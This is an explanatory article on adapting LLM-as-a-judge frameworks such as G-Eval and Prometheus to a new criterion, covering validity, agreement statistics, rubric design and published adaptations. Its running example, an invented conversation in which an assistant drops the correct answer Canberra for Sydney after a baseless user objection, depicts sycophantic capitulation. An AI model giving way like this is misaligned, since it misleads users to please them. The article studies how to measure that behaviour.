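# Adapting General-Purpose LLM Judges to a New Property: What Rewriting the Prompt Can and Cannot Guarantee

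## What an LLM judge is and what adapting one means

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score, label or compare texts, usually texts that another model wrote. The practice, known as LLM-as-a-judge, spread from 2023 as a cheap substitute for human raters on open-ended output such as summaries and chat replies, which no program can check against an answer key. An early systematic study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), compared GPT-4's choices between chat replies with people's choices and found that they agreed more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes how judges have since also been used to label data and to supply feedback for training new models.

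An LLM judge usually works within a judge framework, which consists of a fixed prompt template, a set of inputs, some reasoning steps, an output scale and a rule for computing the score. Two well-known frameworks are G-Eval, which has a general model reason before it scores, and Prometheus, a family of models trained to grade against whatever rubric the user supplies. Both let a researcher add a criterion to the prompt that the framework's developers never tested. A judge given such a criterion is an adapted judge. The alternative is a purpose-built method, which is designed from the start for one property.

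In an invented example, a researcher wants to score whether an assistant abandons a correct answer because the user objects without giving a reason. In one conversation, the assistant correctly says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the user replies only that this sounds wrong, and the assistant apologises and switches to Sydney.

### One text or two, with a reference or without

In pointwise scoring, the judge receives one text and returns a score or a label, such as 5 out of 5 for giving way. In pairwise comparison, it receives two texts and returns a preference or a tie, for example that reply A gives way more than reply B. A listwise judge ranks several texts at once. Pairwise verdicts can rank assistants, but they don't show how often each one gives way, because two assistants will tie whether both always give way or neither ever does. Measuring that frequency requires pointwise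 labels.

Zheng and colleagues saw drawbacks in both pairwise comparison and single scores. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so 20 assistants make 190 pairs. Single scores scale better, but they can miss small differences and are more likely to shift when the judge model changes. Researchers can also turn scores into preferences by choosing the text with the higher score, which lets them test both kinds of judge on the same human choices. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) do this in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*. They show each pair to a pairwise judge in both orders because judges tend to favour the text in a particular position.

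Either kind of judge can work with or without a reference, a correct or model answer included in the prompt. In the Canberra case the reference would be the word "Canberra". Without it, the judge must get the capital right on its own to tell a surrender from a correction. When Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten maths questions, showing the answers in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer as right in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution. The gain is smaller on open-ended text. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), eleven open models scored single answers from 1 to 5, and the preferences inferred from their scores matched human labels 67.8% of the time without a reference and 73.6% with one.

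A reference doesn't always help, either. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on documents of several thousand words. A reference raised its accuracy from 71% to 82% at deciding whether a long chain of reasoning ended in the right answer, but lowered it from 42% to 31% at ranking scientific surveys by structure. This is fairly encouraging for the running example, where the reference settles a matter of fact.

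### From the property to the score

The property is what the researcher wants to measure, here whether the assistant gives way when a user objects without giving a reason. The criterion is the written statement of that property given to the judge. A rubric combines one or more criteria with descriptions of what earns each score or label, and a score is what the judge gives a particular reply. These are easy to confuse. For example, the criterion "the assistant changes its answer after the user disagrees" is broader than the property, because it also covers an assistant that started out wrong and corrected itself.

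Chehbouni and colleagues take these levels from Robert Adcock and David Collier, who distinguished four in political science: a broad concept with all its possible meanings, the definition researchers settle on, the measures they apply and the resulting scores. These levels are easy to confuse when using LLM judges. SummEval, a standard benchmark of human-rated news summaries, defined fluency for its annotators as whether individual sentences are well written and grammatical. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three later papers that used LLM judges to rate what they all called "fluency" on the same benchmark. One kept SummEval's definition, one wrote its own, which included spelling and word choice, and one gave the judge no definition. The scales also varied, from three points to a hundred.

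Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property that its users take it to measure. Reliability is the degree to which the score stays the same when someone repeats the measurement or changes a detail that should not matter. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) notes that validity requires reliability, but a reliable measure can still be invalid. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a thermometer fixed at one reading, which is perfectly stable but does not measure the temperature.

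*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examines a study of AI agents working in a team. The study meant to count falsehoods that an agent asserted, but its prompt told the judge to flag any incompatible statement. As a result, when an agent reported a teammate's mistake, the judge counted a hallucination against the agent reporting it. Three capable judge models reproduced the fault when the re-analysis used the original scoring method, so a better model would not have fixed it. The wrongly counted cases were also more common under one of the conditions that the study compared, so they biased the comparison instead of just adding random error.

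### How researchers check a judge against people

The usual way to check a judge is to have people score a sample of replies and see how well the judge's verdicts match theirs. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of replies on which the two verdicts match. If they match on 8 of 10 replies, accuracy is 80%.

Accuracy flatters a judge when one label dominates. Suppose that people find 10 cases of giving way among 100 replies, and that a judge answers "no" to all 100. It scores 90% and has found nothing. Its true positive rate, the share of real cases that it labels correctly, is 0, while its true negative rate, the same share among the other replies, is 100%. Cohen's kappa makes the correction in a single number:

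$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. Here $P_o$ is 0.9 and $P_e$ is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, which is also 0.9, so kappa is 0. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that raw agreement can substantially overstate judges' consistency on safety labels when one class dominates.

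For graded scores researchers often turn to correlation. Pearson's *r* measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(h, g)}{\sigma_h \, \sigma_g}$$

Here *h* stands for the human scores and *g* for the judge's grades. The covariance in the numerator measures how much the two rise and fall together, and dividing by the product of their standard deviations, $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_g$, keeps *r* between −1 and 1.

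If people score four replies 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the judge scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, Pearson's *r* is 1, even though the judge never matches the human score. Kappa for the same scores is about −0.23. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, uses only the order of the scores. Human scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and judge scores of 1, 2, 3 and 10 have a Spearman correlation of 1 and a Pearson correlation of 0.89.

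So a judge can have a high correlation with human scores and still be too harsh throughout, which is a serious problem for anyone who plans to count the replies above a cut-off. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a hypothetical judge that marks 0.3 points low and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. They then tested how well 54 real models judged whether answers matched a known correct one. Thirty-six reached a correlation of 0.80, but only 27 of those also had a kappa with people that was about as high as the kappa between people, or higher.

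On a graded scale, plain kappa treats a miss by one level the same as a miss by four. Weighted versions penalise larger misses more. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge using a five-level scale matched the human score exactly on 66.7% of items but was within one level on 98.5%, and its weighted kappa was 0.84.

These figures mean little unless we know how well people agree with each other, and both kinds of agreement must be measured the same way. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) shows how a mismatched comparison can mislead. On one of its rubrics, two human raters correlated at 0.474 on average, and a judge and a single rater at 0.418. When the judges were instead compared with the mean of three raters, which is less noisy, their correlation rose to 0.519 and they seemed to outperform the humans.

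### A new rubric makes a new instrument

A piece of notation helps to keep track of what a given check has established. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, a framework for auditing and repairing rubrics, write

$$M_{J,r}(p,x) = J(p,x;r)$$

where *J* is the judge model, *r* the rubric, *p* the prompt and *x* the response to it. In the running example *p* is the conversation up to and including the user's objection, and *x* is the assistant's next message. The measuring instrument is *M*, and it carries both subscripts. Roy and colleagues draw the consequence themselves: the same model with two rubrics is two evaluators.

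Suppose a judge's scores closely track human ratings of summary coherence. That finding is about $M_{J,\text{coherence}}$. When the researcher replaces the coherence rubric with one about giving way to objections, the result is a new instrument, $M_{J,\text{giving way}}$, and nobody has yet compared its scores with human labels. The old result is a reason to think the model can follow a rubric and use a scale, which makes the new instrument worth trying, but it is not evidence that the new scores are right.

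This matters because judges do better on some properties than on others. Mukherjee and colleagues changed only the rubric, keeping the same five judge models, three human raters and set of items, which were answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages.

| Rubric | Judge with human | Human with human |
|---|---|---|
| Task quality (checkable constraints) | 0.418 | 0.474 |
| Hallucinations | 0.239 | 0.364 |
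| Linguistic acceptability | 0.207 | 0.357 |

People also found hallucinations and linguistic acceptability harder to judge than task quality, but that explains only part of the drop in the judges' performance. The judges reached 88% of the human level on task quality, 66% on hallucinations and 58% on linguistic acceptability.

An older and broader survey, *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024), also found uneven agreement with people. It tested 11 models on 20 datasets with human annotations, using kappa for labels and Spearman's correlation for grades. GPT-4o's correlation with people was 0.78 on generated recipes and 0.22 on persona-based chat. Its kappa on medical safety was 0.01, partly because models often gave explanations when the task called for a label, and the researchers replaced every invalid response with a random one. The best judges of 2026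 may well have narrowed such gaps, and following the output format more reliably would by itself remove some of them. Still, *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) finds that judges were good stand-ins for people on whether an explanation of a software failure gets the cause right and helps with the repair, but noticeably worse on whether it is brief.

A judge's good record on many properties is some reason to trust it on a new one, but doesn't show that it will work there. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from Anthropic that tests models for any behaviour a researcher describes. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand, and the scores of their best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with theirs. However, the transcripts covered 12 behaviours, which leaves three or four for each, so a judge could fail completely on one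 behaviour and hardly change the pooled correlation. Gupta and colleagues themselves say that trust in the results depends on checking the judge on the behaviour under study. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* did this check properly, comparing its judge with five experts separately on each of its three properties. The kappas were 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84, all within the range of agreement between the experts.

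In *LLJ Cards*, a set of reporting guidelines for LLM judges, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers often treat judges as already validated by earlier studies and use them on new tasks without checking them again. They point out that, in measurement theory, validity applies to the interpretation of scores in a context, not to the test itself.

A researcher who upgrades the model but keeps the rubric changes the other subscript, and so also changes instruments. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) finds that the new scores often differ by more than a uniform shift towards harsher or milder scoring. Some items change order in the ranking, and then no conversion formula can recover the old results.

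### Why researchers adapt a judge, and what they use it for

Researchers often adapt a general-purpose judge instead of building a method for the property because they have no human labels to build one from. For example, nobody has a set of conversations labelled for whether the assistant gave way to an objection that came with no argument, and collecting one takes weeks and money. *AutoMetrics* (2025), which generates evaluators automatically, classes G-Eval and a Prometheus-style rubric as cheap to produce, and fine-tuned models and prompts built from labelled examples as expensive. Speed also matters. Gupta and colleagues needed only a few days to devise and run tests of four behaviours on 16 models. Researchers who do build a method for the property also need a baseline to compare it with, and for a new property there may be none until someone adapts a general-purpose judge.

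That last motive gives the adapted judge a different job from the others. Under the other motives, the judge is a measuring tool, and its scores are the finding or are used to decide what goes into it. *STELLAR-E* (2026), a system that generates test data for AI applications, rewrites G-Eval's criteria for each stage, extends the scale to 1–10 and treats a score of 8 as satisfactory. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) uses Prometheus to score bias and harmfulness. It cites the model's record of agreement with people on other benchmarks, but its evidence for bias and harmfulness comes from a manual check of 50 items per category, with an inter-rater kappa of 0.86.

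The judge's second job is to serve as a baseline for another method to beat. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) uses Prometheus 2 as its specialised baseline for judging how AI agents call software tools. Since that model grades one thing at a time, the benchmark calls it four times per record and changes only the rubric block between calls. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025) compares several hallucination detectors for systems that answer from retrieved documents. For Prometheus, it "minimally modified" the description of each rating to suit the case.

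A bad adaptation causes different problems depending on whether the judge is used as a tool or as a baseline. If the researcher in the running example uses the adapted judge as a tool and it misses half the surrenders, the published rate for every assistant is too low. If the same judge is the baseline for a new detector of surrenders, its misses make the detector look better, which benefits the person who wrote the weak prompt.

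## How G-Eval and Prometheus take in a new criterion

G-Eval and Prometheus both accept a criterion as text. G-Eval puts it into a prompt for any general-purpose model, while the Prometheus models require it in the fixed layout they were trained on. In both cases, a new criterion changes only some parts of the framework, and the unchanged parts can determine whether the new score is meaningful.

### From criterion to score in G-Eval

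Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) tested the *G-EVAL* framework on two tasks, summarising news and replying in a conversation. The prompt for summaries starts with a short task description, which asks the judge to rate one summary on one metric, and then gives the criterion and its scale. For coherence, it sets a scale of 1 to 5, defines the criterion as "the collective quality of all sentences", and adds that a good summary builds from one sentence to the next.

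Liu and colleagues then add the heading "Evaluation Steps" and let the model write the steps. For coherence, it wrote three: read the article and find its main points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score from 1 to 5. They call these steps a chain of thought, but the model writes them before it receives any summary, and the same steps are used for every summary.

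The steps a model writes for itself can also widen the criterion. Steps for judging coherence, for example, may check whether a summary covers the main points, but that has more to do with relevance, which SummEval rates separately. A researcher who lets the model write steps for a new property should read them as closely as the criterion, because the judge will follow both.

After the steps come the article and the summary, and at the end a form with the name of the criterion and a blank for the score. The judge could simply fill in a 4. Liu and colleagues saw two problems with this. One number, such as 3, often dominates, and models tend to give whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, so many texts tie. Their solution uses the probability that the model gives to each possible score:

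$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i)\, s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is a point on the scale and $p(s_i)$ is its probability. Suppose that the judge gives the scores 1 to 5 the probabilities 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25. The final score is

$$1(0.05) + 2(0.10) + 3(0.20) + 4(0.40) + 5(0.25) = 3.70$$

The probabilities for a second text might be 0.02, 0.05, 0.13, 0.45 and 0.35, which give a weighted average of 4.06. The most likely single score is 4 for both texts, so a judge that printed only that score would rate them equal.

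Some providers hide these probabilities, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 at the time, so Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a score 20 times at temperature 1, which keeps the answers random, and used the share of each answer as its probability. If the first text gets one 1, two 2s, four 3s, eight 4s and five 5s, the average is again 3.70. Another 20 answers would probably give a slightly different average. With these probabilities, a single answer has a standard deviation of 1.1, so the average of 20 has a standard error of $1.1/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.25. This error hardly matters when a researcher averages over hundreds of texts, but it is large compared with the 0.36 gap between the two texts above.

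To see what each part contributes, Liu and colleagues took parts away and measured GPT-4's Spearman correlation with human ratings on SummEval:

| Version of G-Eval | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.514 |
| Without probability weighting | 0.502 |
| Without the self-written steps | 0.500 |
| Only a request to score each dimension from 1 to 5 | 0.479 |

The last row is the most relevant to adaptation. GPT-4 did nearly as well without definitions of the properties it was rating, evidently because it already had a usable notion of familiar ideas like coherence and fluency. Giving way to an unexplained objection is a less standard criterion, so its wording probably matters more, and this experiment can't show how well that wording works.

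The underlying model also matters, more for some properties than for others. On Topical-Chat, a set of human-rated conversation replies, G-Eval's average Pearson correlation with the human ratings was 0.574 using GPT-3.5 and 0.575 using GPT-4. On QAGS, which tests whether summaries are factually consistent with their source, it was 0.344 using GPT-3.5 and 0.599 using GPT-4.

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation*, re-examined two of G-Eval's design choices. They found that having the model write its own evaluation steps does not always bring its scores closer to human ratings, and that asking for only a number is worse than also asking the model to explain its rating. They got the second result with ChatGPT in 2023, so a current model may behave differently.

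### The running example in G-Eval

The prompt that Liu and colleagues wrote for engagingness is the best starting point for the running example because it already takes a conversation as input. The table shows a shortened version of that prompt next to an invented adaptation, in which the new criterion is only a first attempt.

| Part | Before: engagingness | After: giving way |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Rate a possible next response in a conversation on one metric | Rate the assistant's latest reply in a conversation on one metric |
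| Criterion | Is the response dull or interesting? | Does the assistant abandon a correct answer although the user gave no reason for objecting? |
| Scores | 1 dull; 2 somewhat interesting; 3 interesting | 1 keeps the correct answer; 2 wavers; 3 switches to a wrong answer |
| Steps | Read everything; rate the response; explain the rating briefly | Check the first answer against the correct one; check whether the user gave a reason; compare the latest reply with the first answer; rate it |
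| Inputs | Conversation, interesting fact, response | Conversation up to the objection, correct answer, latest reply |
| Form | Engagingness: | Giving way: |

The inputs fit so well partly by luck. Replies in Topical-Chat draw on a given fact, so the prompt has a slot for one, and the correct answer can go there. The prompt for summaries has slots only for a document and a summary, so a researcher who started from it would have to add a slot and change the code that fills it, as well as rewrite the text.

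Wording left over from the original prompt can also cause problems. The original steps for engagingness end with an instruction to give a brief explanation, but the form below them allows only scores. Anyone who copies the template and replaces only the criterion keeps that contradiction.

The scale also now runs the other way, so a 3, which used to be a good score, is now the worst. If the researcher's code averages several G-Eval scores into one quality figure, an assistant that always gives way will raise its figure by doing so.

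Another difficulty is that the judge must choose between 1 and 3 even when the question of giving way doesn't arise, because the assistant's first answer was wrong or the user gave a reason. The researcher can remove such conversations beforehand or add a "not applicable" label, but the label has no numerical value, so adding it requires changing the weighted sum.

The weighted sum also causes problems when a property is closer to yes-or-no than a matter of degree. Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 0.5 to a score of 1 and 0.5 to a score of 3. The weighted sum is 2, the score for an assistant that wavers, even though the judge assigned that score no probability. Offering only 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes" would be clearer, because the weighted sum would then be the probability of "yes".

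### How Prometheus learned to use rubrics

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *PROMETHEUS*, trained the first two models of the family, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The successor paper by Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), *PROMETHEUS 2*, writes the task as a function:

$$f_{\text{direct}} : (i, r, a, e) \mapsto (v_r, s), \qquad s \in \{1,2,3,4,5\}$$

The judge receives an instruction *i*, a response *r* to that instruction, a reference answer *a* that would deserve a 5, and a rubric *e* that describes each score from 1 to 5. It writes feedback $v_r$ and then gives a score *s*.

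To make the training data for the first Prometheus, Kim and colleagues wrote 50 rubrics by hand and had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000. GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions for each rubric and five responses to each instruction, one for each score, with matching feedback. This gave 100,000 examples, 20,000 at each score. The "correct" score in each example is the score that GPT-4 wrote the response to fit.

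Prometheus 2 can also compare two responses. Kim and colleagues paired up the five responses to each instruction, which makes ten pairs, and GPT-4 wrote new feedback on the differences. They trained one model on single responses and another on pairs, and then merged the two sets of weights. In the simplest version of merging, each weight in the final model is an average of the two:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \alpha\,\theta_d + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_p$$

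$\theta_d$ and $\theta_p$ are the weights of the two models, and $\alpha$ sets how much each contributes. The released models use a more elaborate variant. In pairwise mode, the rubric contains only the criterion, without the five score descriptions, so a researcher who switches to pairs can no longer include a description of what separates a 2 from a 3.

### Why a trained rubric format is not enough

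The first Prometheus seemed to handle new rubrics as well as those it was trained on. The 13-billion-parameter model's scores had a Pearson correlation with the intended scores of 0.861 on test examples that used training rubrics and 0.860 on examples that used a set of 50 new rubrics.

However, Kim and colleagues made those examples the same way as the training data, by having GPT-4 write responses to specification. On three outside benchmarks, Vicuna Bench, MT Bench and FLASK, the model's scores correlated with GPT-4's scores for the same responses at 0.466, 0.473 and 0.467. Kim and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the instructions, which are long and detailed in the training data but short in the outside benchmarks. If so, a new kind of input can worsen the judge's scoring even when the rubric is clear.

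Another of their experiments suggests that the high figures do not depend much on the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version without rubrics, and its correlation on the examples with new rubrics was still 0.745, compared with 0.847 for the normal version. A response that GPT-4 wrote to deserve a 1 is probably worse in many ways than one it wrote to deserve a 5, so a judge can often guess the score without knowing the criterion. Leaving out the reference answers lowered the correlation further, to 0.626.

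Prometheus had a correlation of 0.897 with human scores, slightly above GPT-4's 0.882, on 45 responses that each had a different rubric. The test left out coding and maths. Because each rubric was used on only one response, we can't tell from this correlation how well Prometheus applies any one rubric. The mixed transcripts in *Bloom* have the same limitation.

Prometheus 2 did better than the first Prometheus, though the gap between familiar and unfamiliar material remained. Its larger version had a correlation of 0.898 on its makers' own test set, but its correlation with people was 0.555 on FLASK, which has 12 rubrics and 2,000 responses. On FLASK, the first Prometheus had reached 0.449, and the GPT-4 version in the same test reached 0.679. All these models are old, and we can't infer from these figures how a current model would do with the same prompt.

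There is also some evidence that training a judge on specific criteria helps it apply those criteria. For the first Prometheus paper, Kim and colleagues trained a second 13-billion-parameter model only on FLASK's 12 rubrics. Its scores correlated with GPT-4's more strongly than Prometheus's did on FLASK (0.517 against 0.467), but less strongly on Vicuna Bench (0.307 against 0.466).

Prometheus will probably accept a rubric about giving way and return a well-formed score, but the only way to check whether the score follows the rubric is to test Prometheus on conversations where the assistant gives way and others where it does not.

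### The running example in Prometheus

The next table adapts a Prometheus prompt. The old criterion, whether a response is formal enough to send to one's boss, is an example from the first Prometheus paper. Everything else in the table is invented.

| Input | Before: formality | After: giving way |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A request for an email asking for a day off | The question about Australia's capital, the answer "Canberra" and the user's remark that this sounds wrong |
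| Response | The draft email | An apology and the answer "Sydney" |
| Reference answer | A suitably formal email | A polite reply that keeps to Canberra |
| Criterion | Is the response formal enough to send to one's boss? | Does the assistant keep a correct answer when the user objects without giving a reason? |
| Score 1 | Full of slang | Switches to a wrong answer |
| Score 3 | Formal in parts | Wavers |
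| Score 5 | Formal throughout | Keeps the correct answer |

The format requires five levels even if the property doesn't have five, so scores 2 and 4 also need descriptions. It isn't obvious what they should be. An assistant might keep its answer but apologise for it, or say that both cities could be right.

This scale is the reverse of the one in the G-Eval example, where a high score meant giving way. Prometheus needs a reference answer that deserves a 5. If 5 meant giving way, the reference answer would have to give way too, and a researcher who entered the correct answer would be showing the judge the wrong behaviour for that score. It is safer to keep 5 for the good reply and convert the score *s* to 6 − *s* afterwards.

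Putting a whole conversation into the instruction slot has a precedent. For MT Bench, which has conversations of several turns, Kim and colleagues gave Prometheus the earlier dialogue as input and had it grade only the last turn. But the training data consists of single instructions and responses, so a conversation with an earlier answer and an objection is still an unusual input for these models.

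### What rewriting the prompt cannot change

The researcher can freely rewrite the criterion, the steps and the score descriptions. A new criterion does not by itself change which inputs the judge receives, how much text it judges at once, whether the surrounding code treats a higher score as better or worse, or how the framework computes the score. It also does not change what a model such as Prometheus learned in training.

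The inputs come first, because no instruction can make up for missing information. Here are four short conversations about the capital of Australia:

| Case | First answer | User's objection | Last answer | Does the assistant give way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Canberra | No reason | Sydney | Yes |
| B | Canberra | Cites an atlas | Sydney | No, the user gave a reason |
| C | Sydney | No reason | Sydney | No, it was wrong all along |
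| D | Sydney | No reason | Canberra | No, it corrected itself |

Suppose the judge receives only the last message, *x*, and that *x* is "The capital is Sydney." in A, B and C. In the notation used earlier, the judge then computes $J(x;r)$ instead of $J(p,x;r)$, where *p* is the conversation before *x* and *r* is the rubric. Since *x* is the same in all three cases, the judge has the same probability of outputting "yes" in each, whatever the rubric and however capable the model. Real replies sometimes include an apology that hints at a change of mind, which might separate A from C, but assistants also apologise when the user has given a reason, as in B.

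Given the whole conversation, the judge can distinguish A from B by the objection and from C by the first answer. To distinguish A from D, it also needs the correct answer, which the researcher should supply for any fact more obscure than the name of a capital city.

This problem rules out some well-known frameworks altogether. FActScore, built for long factual texts such as biographies, breaks a text into small claims and checks each against a source such as Wikipedia. The faithfulness score in RAGAS, a toolkit for systems that answer from retrieved documents, does the same with the documents as the source. Both report the share of claims that the source supports:

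$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}}$$

In cases A, B and C, the last message makes one claim, that the capital is Sydney, which an encyclopaedia contradicts, so all three score 0 out of 1. New instructions could change what counts as a claim or as support, but they wouldn't add the assistant's first answer, which is in neither the last message nor the encyclopaedia. The formula is also a poor fit for the property. If the assistant gives in on one point in a reply that makes nine other, correct claims, the score is 0.9. If it only says that the user is right, there may be no factual claim to check.

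To avoid this, the researcher could use the conversation as the source. But the claim about Sydney in case A and the claim about Canberra in case D would then both contradict the earlier answer, so the framework would detect changes of answer, including good ones. Another option is to score the first and last answers separately against an encyclopaedia and subtract the first score from the last. The score falls from 1 to 0 in A and B, stays at 0 in C and rises from 0 to 1 in D. Only A and B still look the same, and checking whether the user gave a reason would separate them. But this requires new inputs and a new calculation, so the researcher has largely built a method specific to this property.

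The result also depends on how much text the judge scores at once. Suppose a user objects three times, and the assistant holds firm twice and then gives in. If the judge scores each reply, the assistant gives in one time out of three, but if it scores the whole conversation, the rate is one out of one. Both measures are reasonable, but the first is the share of replies in which the assistant gives in, and the second is the share of conversations. A framework built to score single replies will produce the first unless the researcher changes its input.

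### What real adaptations changed

Four studies show how much judges called G-Eval can differ from the original. *STELLAR-E* uses its version to filter generated test questions and answers and to score models on them. *Towards Optimizing and Evaluating a Retrieval Augmented QA Chatbot using LLMs* (Afzal, Kowsik and colleagues, 2024) adapts both G-Eval and Prometheus to rate a chatbot that answers employees' questions at the software company SAP. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (Maram, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) measures how closely generated reviews match what a particular user would write. *Towards the Holographic Characteristic of LLMs for Efficient Short-text Generation* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rates short chat replies.

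| Study | Scale | Evaluation steps | Score | Inputs besides the text judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *STELLAR-E* | 1–10 | None in the prompt | One integer per criterion, then the mean | User's prompt |
| Afzal and colleagues | 1–5 | Written for the criterion | One integer | Question and reference answer |
| Maram and colleagues | 0–4 | None in the prompt | Weighted over 20 samples | Instruction and a reference text |
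| Qian and colleagues | 1–5 | The same for every criterion | One number | Earlier dialogue |

Only Maram and colleagues kept the probability weighting, running the judge 20 times at temperature 1 as in the original. They took their prompt from an earlier paper on personalised text, so the score calculation is the main part of G-Eval that remains. *STELLAR-E* instead sets the temperature to 0 to make the scores more reliable. The judge should then give nearly the same answer every time, so sampling is pointless. It has the judge give a single integer, so the ties that Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid can return.

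Besides lengthening the scale and setting a cut-off of 8, *STELLAR-E* runs each criterion separately so that one score does not influence the next. The paper describes a scale from 1 to 10, but the printed prompt specifies an integer from 0 to 10. The prompt also instructs the judge to penalise inaccurate results heavily, because a low score must be very low to move the average. That instruction changes what a 3 or a 4 means, so anyone comparing these scores with those from another G-Eval setup needs to know about it.

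Qian and colleagues gave the steps less attention. They used the same three to rate informativeness, coherence and humanness: read the criteria, read the dialogue and assign a score. These steps are harmless but add nothing to the criterion. In the running example, a useful step would be to compare the first and last answers.

Changing the inputs had larger consequences. Maram and colleagues first compared each generated review with the one the user had actually written. They then rewrote the prompt to consider only style or only content, but kept the same inputs. In a further test, they replaced the real review with four of the user's past reviews and asked how likely it was that the same person had written the generated review. This version needed new inputs because it measures how well a review matches the user's general habits rather than a single text.

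In the study's method, one model drafts a review, a second criticises it, and the first revises it. On Goodreads book reviews, with the same judge and the same two models, this raised the score from 0.534 to 0.610 when the reference was the real review, but only from 0.67 to 0.69 when it was the past reviews. Most of the apparent gain disappeared when the inputs changed, but the prompt's wording had changed too.

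Afzal and colleagues show how an input can unintentionally change a criterion. They describe G-Eval and Prometheus as reference-free, but include a reference answer in both prompts. In the G-Eval prompt, they tell the judge to treat the reference as the perfect answer and to rate how well the chatbot's answer matches it on the given metric. This makes sense for truthfulness but is odd for readability, since an answer can be clear and look nothing like the reference.

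Their Prometheus prompt kept the layout used in the model's training, with a description for each of the five scores. But the descriptions are generic, ranging from a very low to an excellent "correlation with the criteria description". They would fit any property, so they don't specify how an answer that scores 2 for readability differs from one that scores 4.

*STELLAR-E* includes diverse language and types among its criteria for test questions, but its judge scores each question individually. Diversity is a property of a set of questions, so no rewording of the criterion would let the judge assess it while receiving one question at a time. A later stage of the pipeline handles diversity properly. It turns each question and its answer into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, measures the distances between these lists, and discards items that are too close to others.

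*STELLAR-E* may also leave out an input the judge needs. Its criteria for scoring models refer to an expected answer, but the printed prompt, which is used at every stage of evaluation, has no separate slot for one. The developers may have put the expected answer inside the user's prompt, but the paper doesn't explain this. Without it, the judge would have to guess the expected answer.

The study by Afzal and colleagues gives the most useful comparison with people of the four. One expert rated 100 answers from each of three models, and Afzal and colleagues conclude that the two adapted judges come very close to human evaluation on average. For the readability of GPT-4's answers, the expert's average was 4.76 and G-Eval's was 4.49, but the Spearman correlation between their scores was only 0.139. For the usability of ChatGPT's answers, even the averages were far apart, at 3.32 for the expert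 and 4.67 for G-Eval. G-Eval did much better on truthfulness, with correlations between 0.452 and 0.726 across the three models. The low correlations may be partly because nearly every answer got a 4 or a 5, and a single expert may have unusual tastes. Still, the same framework and reference answers worked far better for one criterion than for another.

*STELLAR-E* leaves human evaluation to future work. Qian and colleagues report their scores in a table headed "Human evaluation results", but according to the caption, GPT-3.5 produced them. They justify using GPT-3.5 by citing G-Eval's high agreement with people, which Liu and colleagues had measured with different prompts.

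## Turning the new property into a definition and a rubric

If a criterion describes the wrong property, an obedient judge will measure the wrong property. To get from a property to a rubric, a researcher has to define the property, choose observable signs of it, and describe which signs earn which score. Here is one possible chain for the running example:

| Link | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Property | Whether the assistant abandons a correct answer because the user objects without giving a reason |
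| Definition | The first answer was correct, the user disagreed without offering evidence or an argument, and the latest answer is wrong |
| Observable signs | The first answer matches the reference; the objection contains no fact, source or argument; the latest answer contradicts the reference |
| Score descriptions | "Yes" if all three signs are present; "no" if the first two are present but the latest answer is still correct; "not applicable" otherwise |

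The second row already omits the word "because". A transcript shows that the assistant changed its answer after the objection, but no rubric can determine from a single transcript whether the objection caused the change. The assistant might also have changed its answer if the user had simply asked again. The researcher could estimate how often that happens by running the same conversations with a neutral follow-up question.

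Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, describe how to look for such gaps in measures of things nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness. Among other things, they ask whether people disagree about what the property means, whether the measure includes all the relevant signs and no others, and whether it combines them in a way that fits the property. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to AI in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. They argue that evaluators often go from a broad concept to a measuring instrument without writing down a definition. When two instruments then give different results, it is hard to tell whether their makers disagree about the concept or only about how to detect it.

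### One name for different properties

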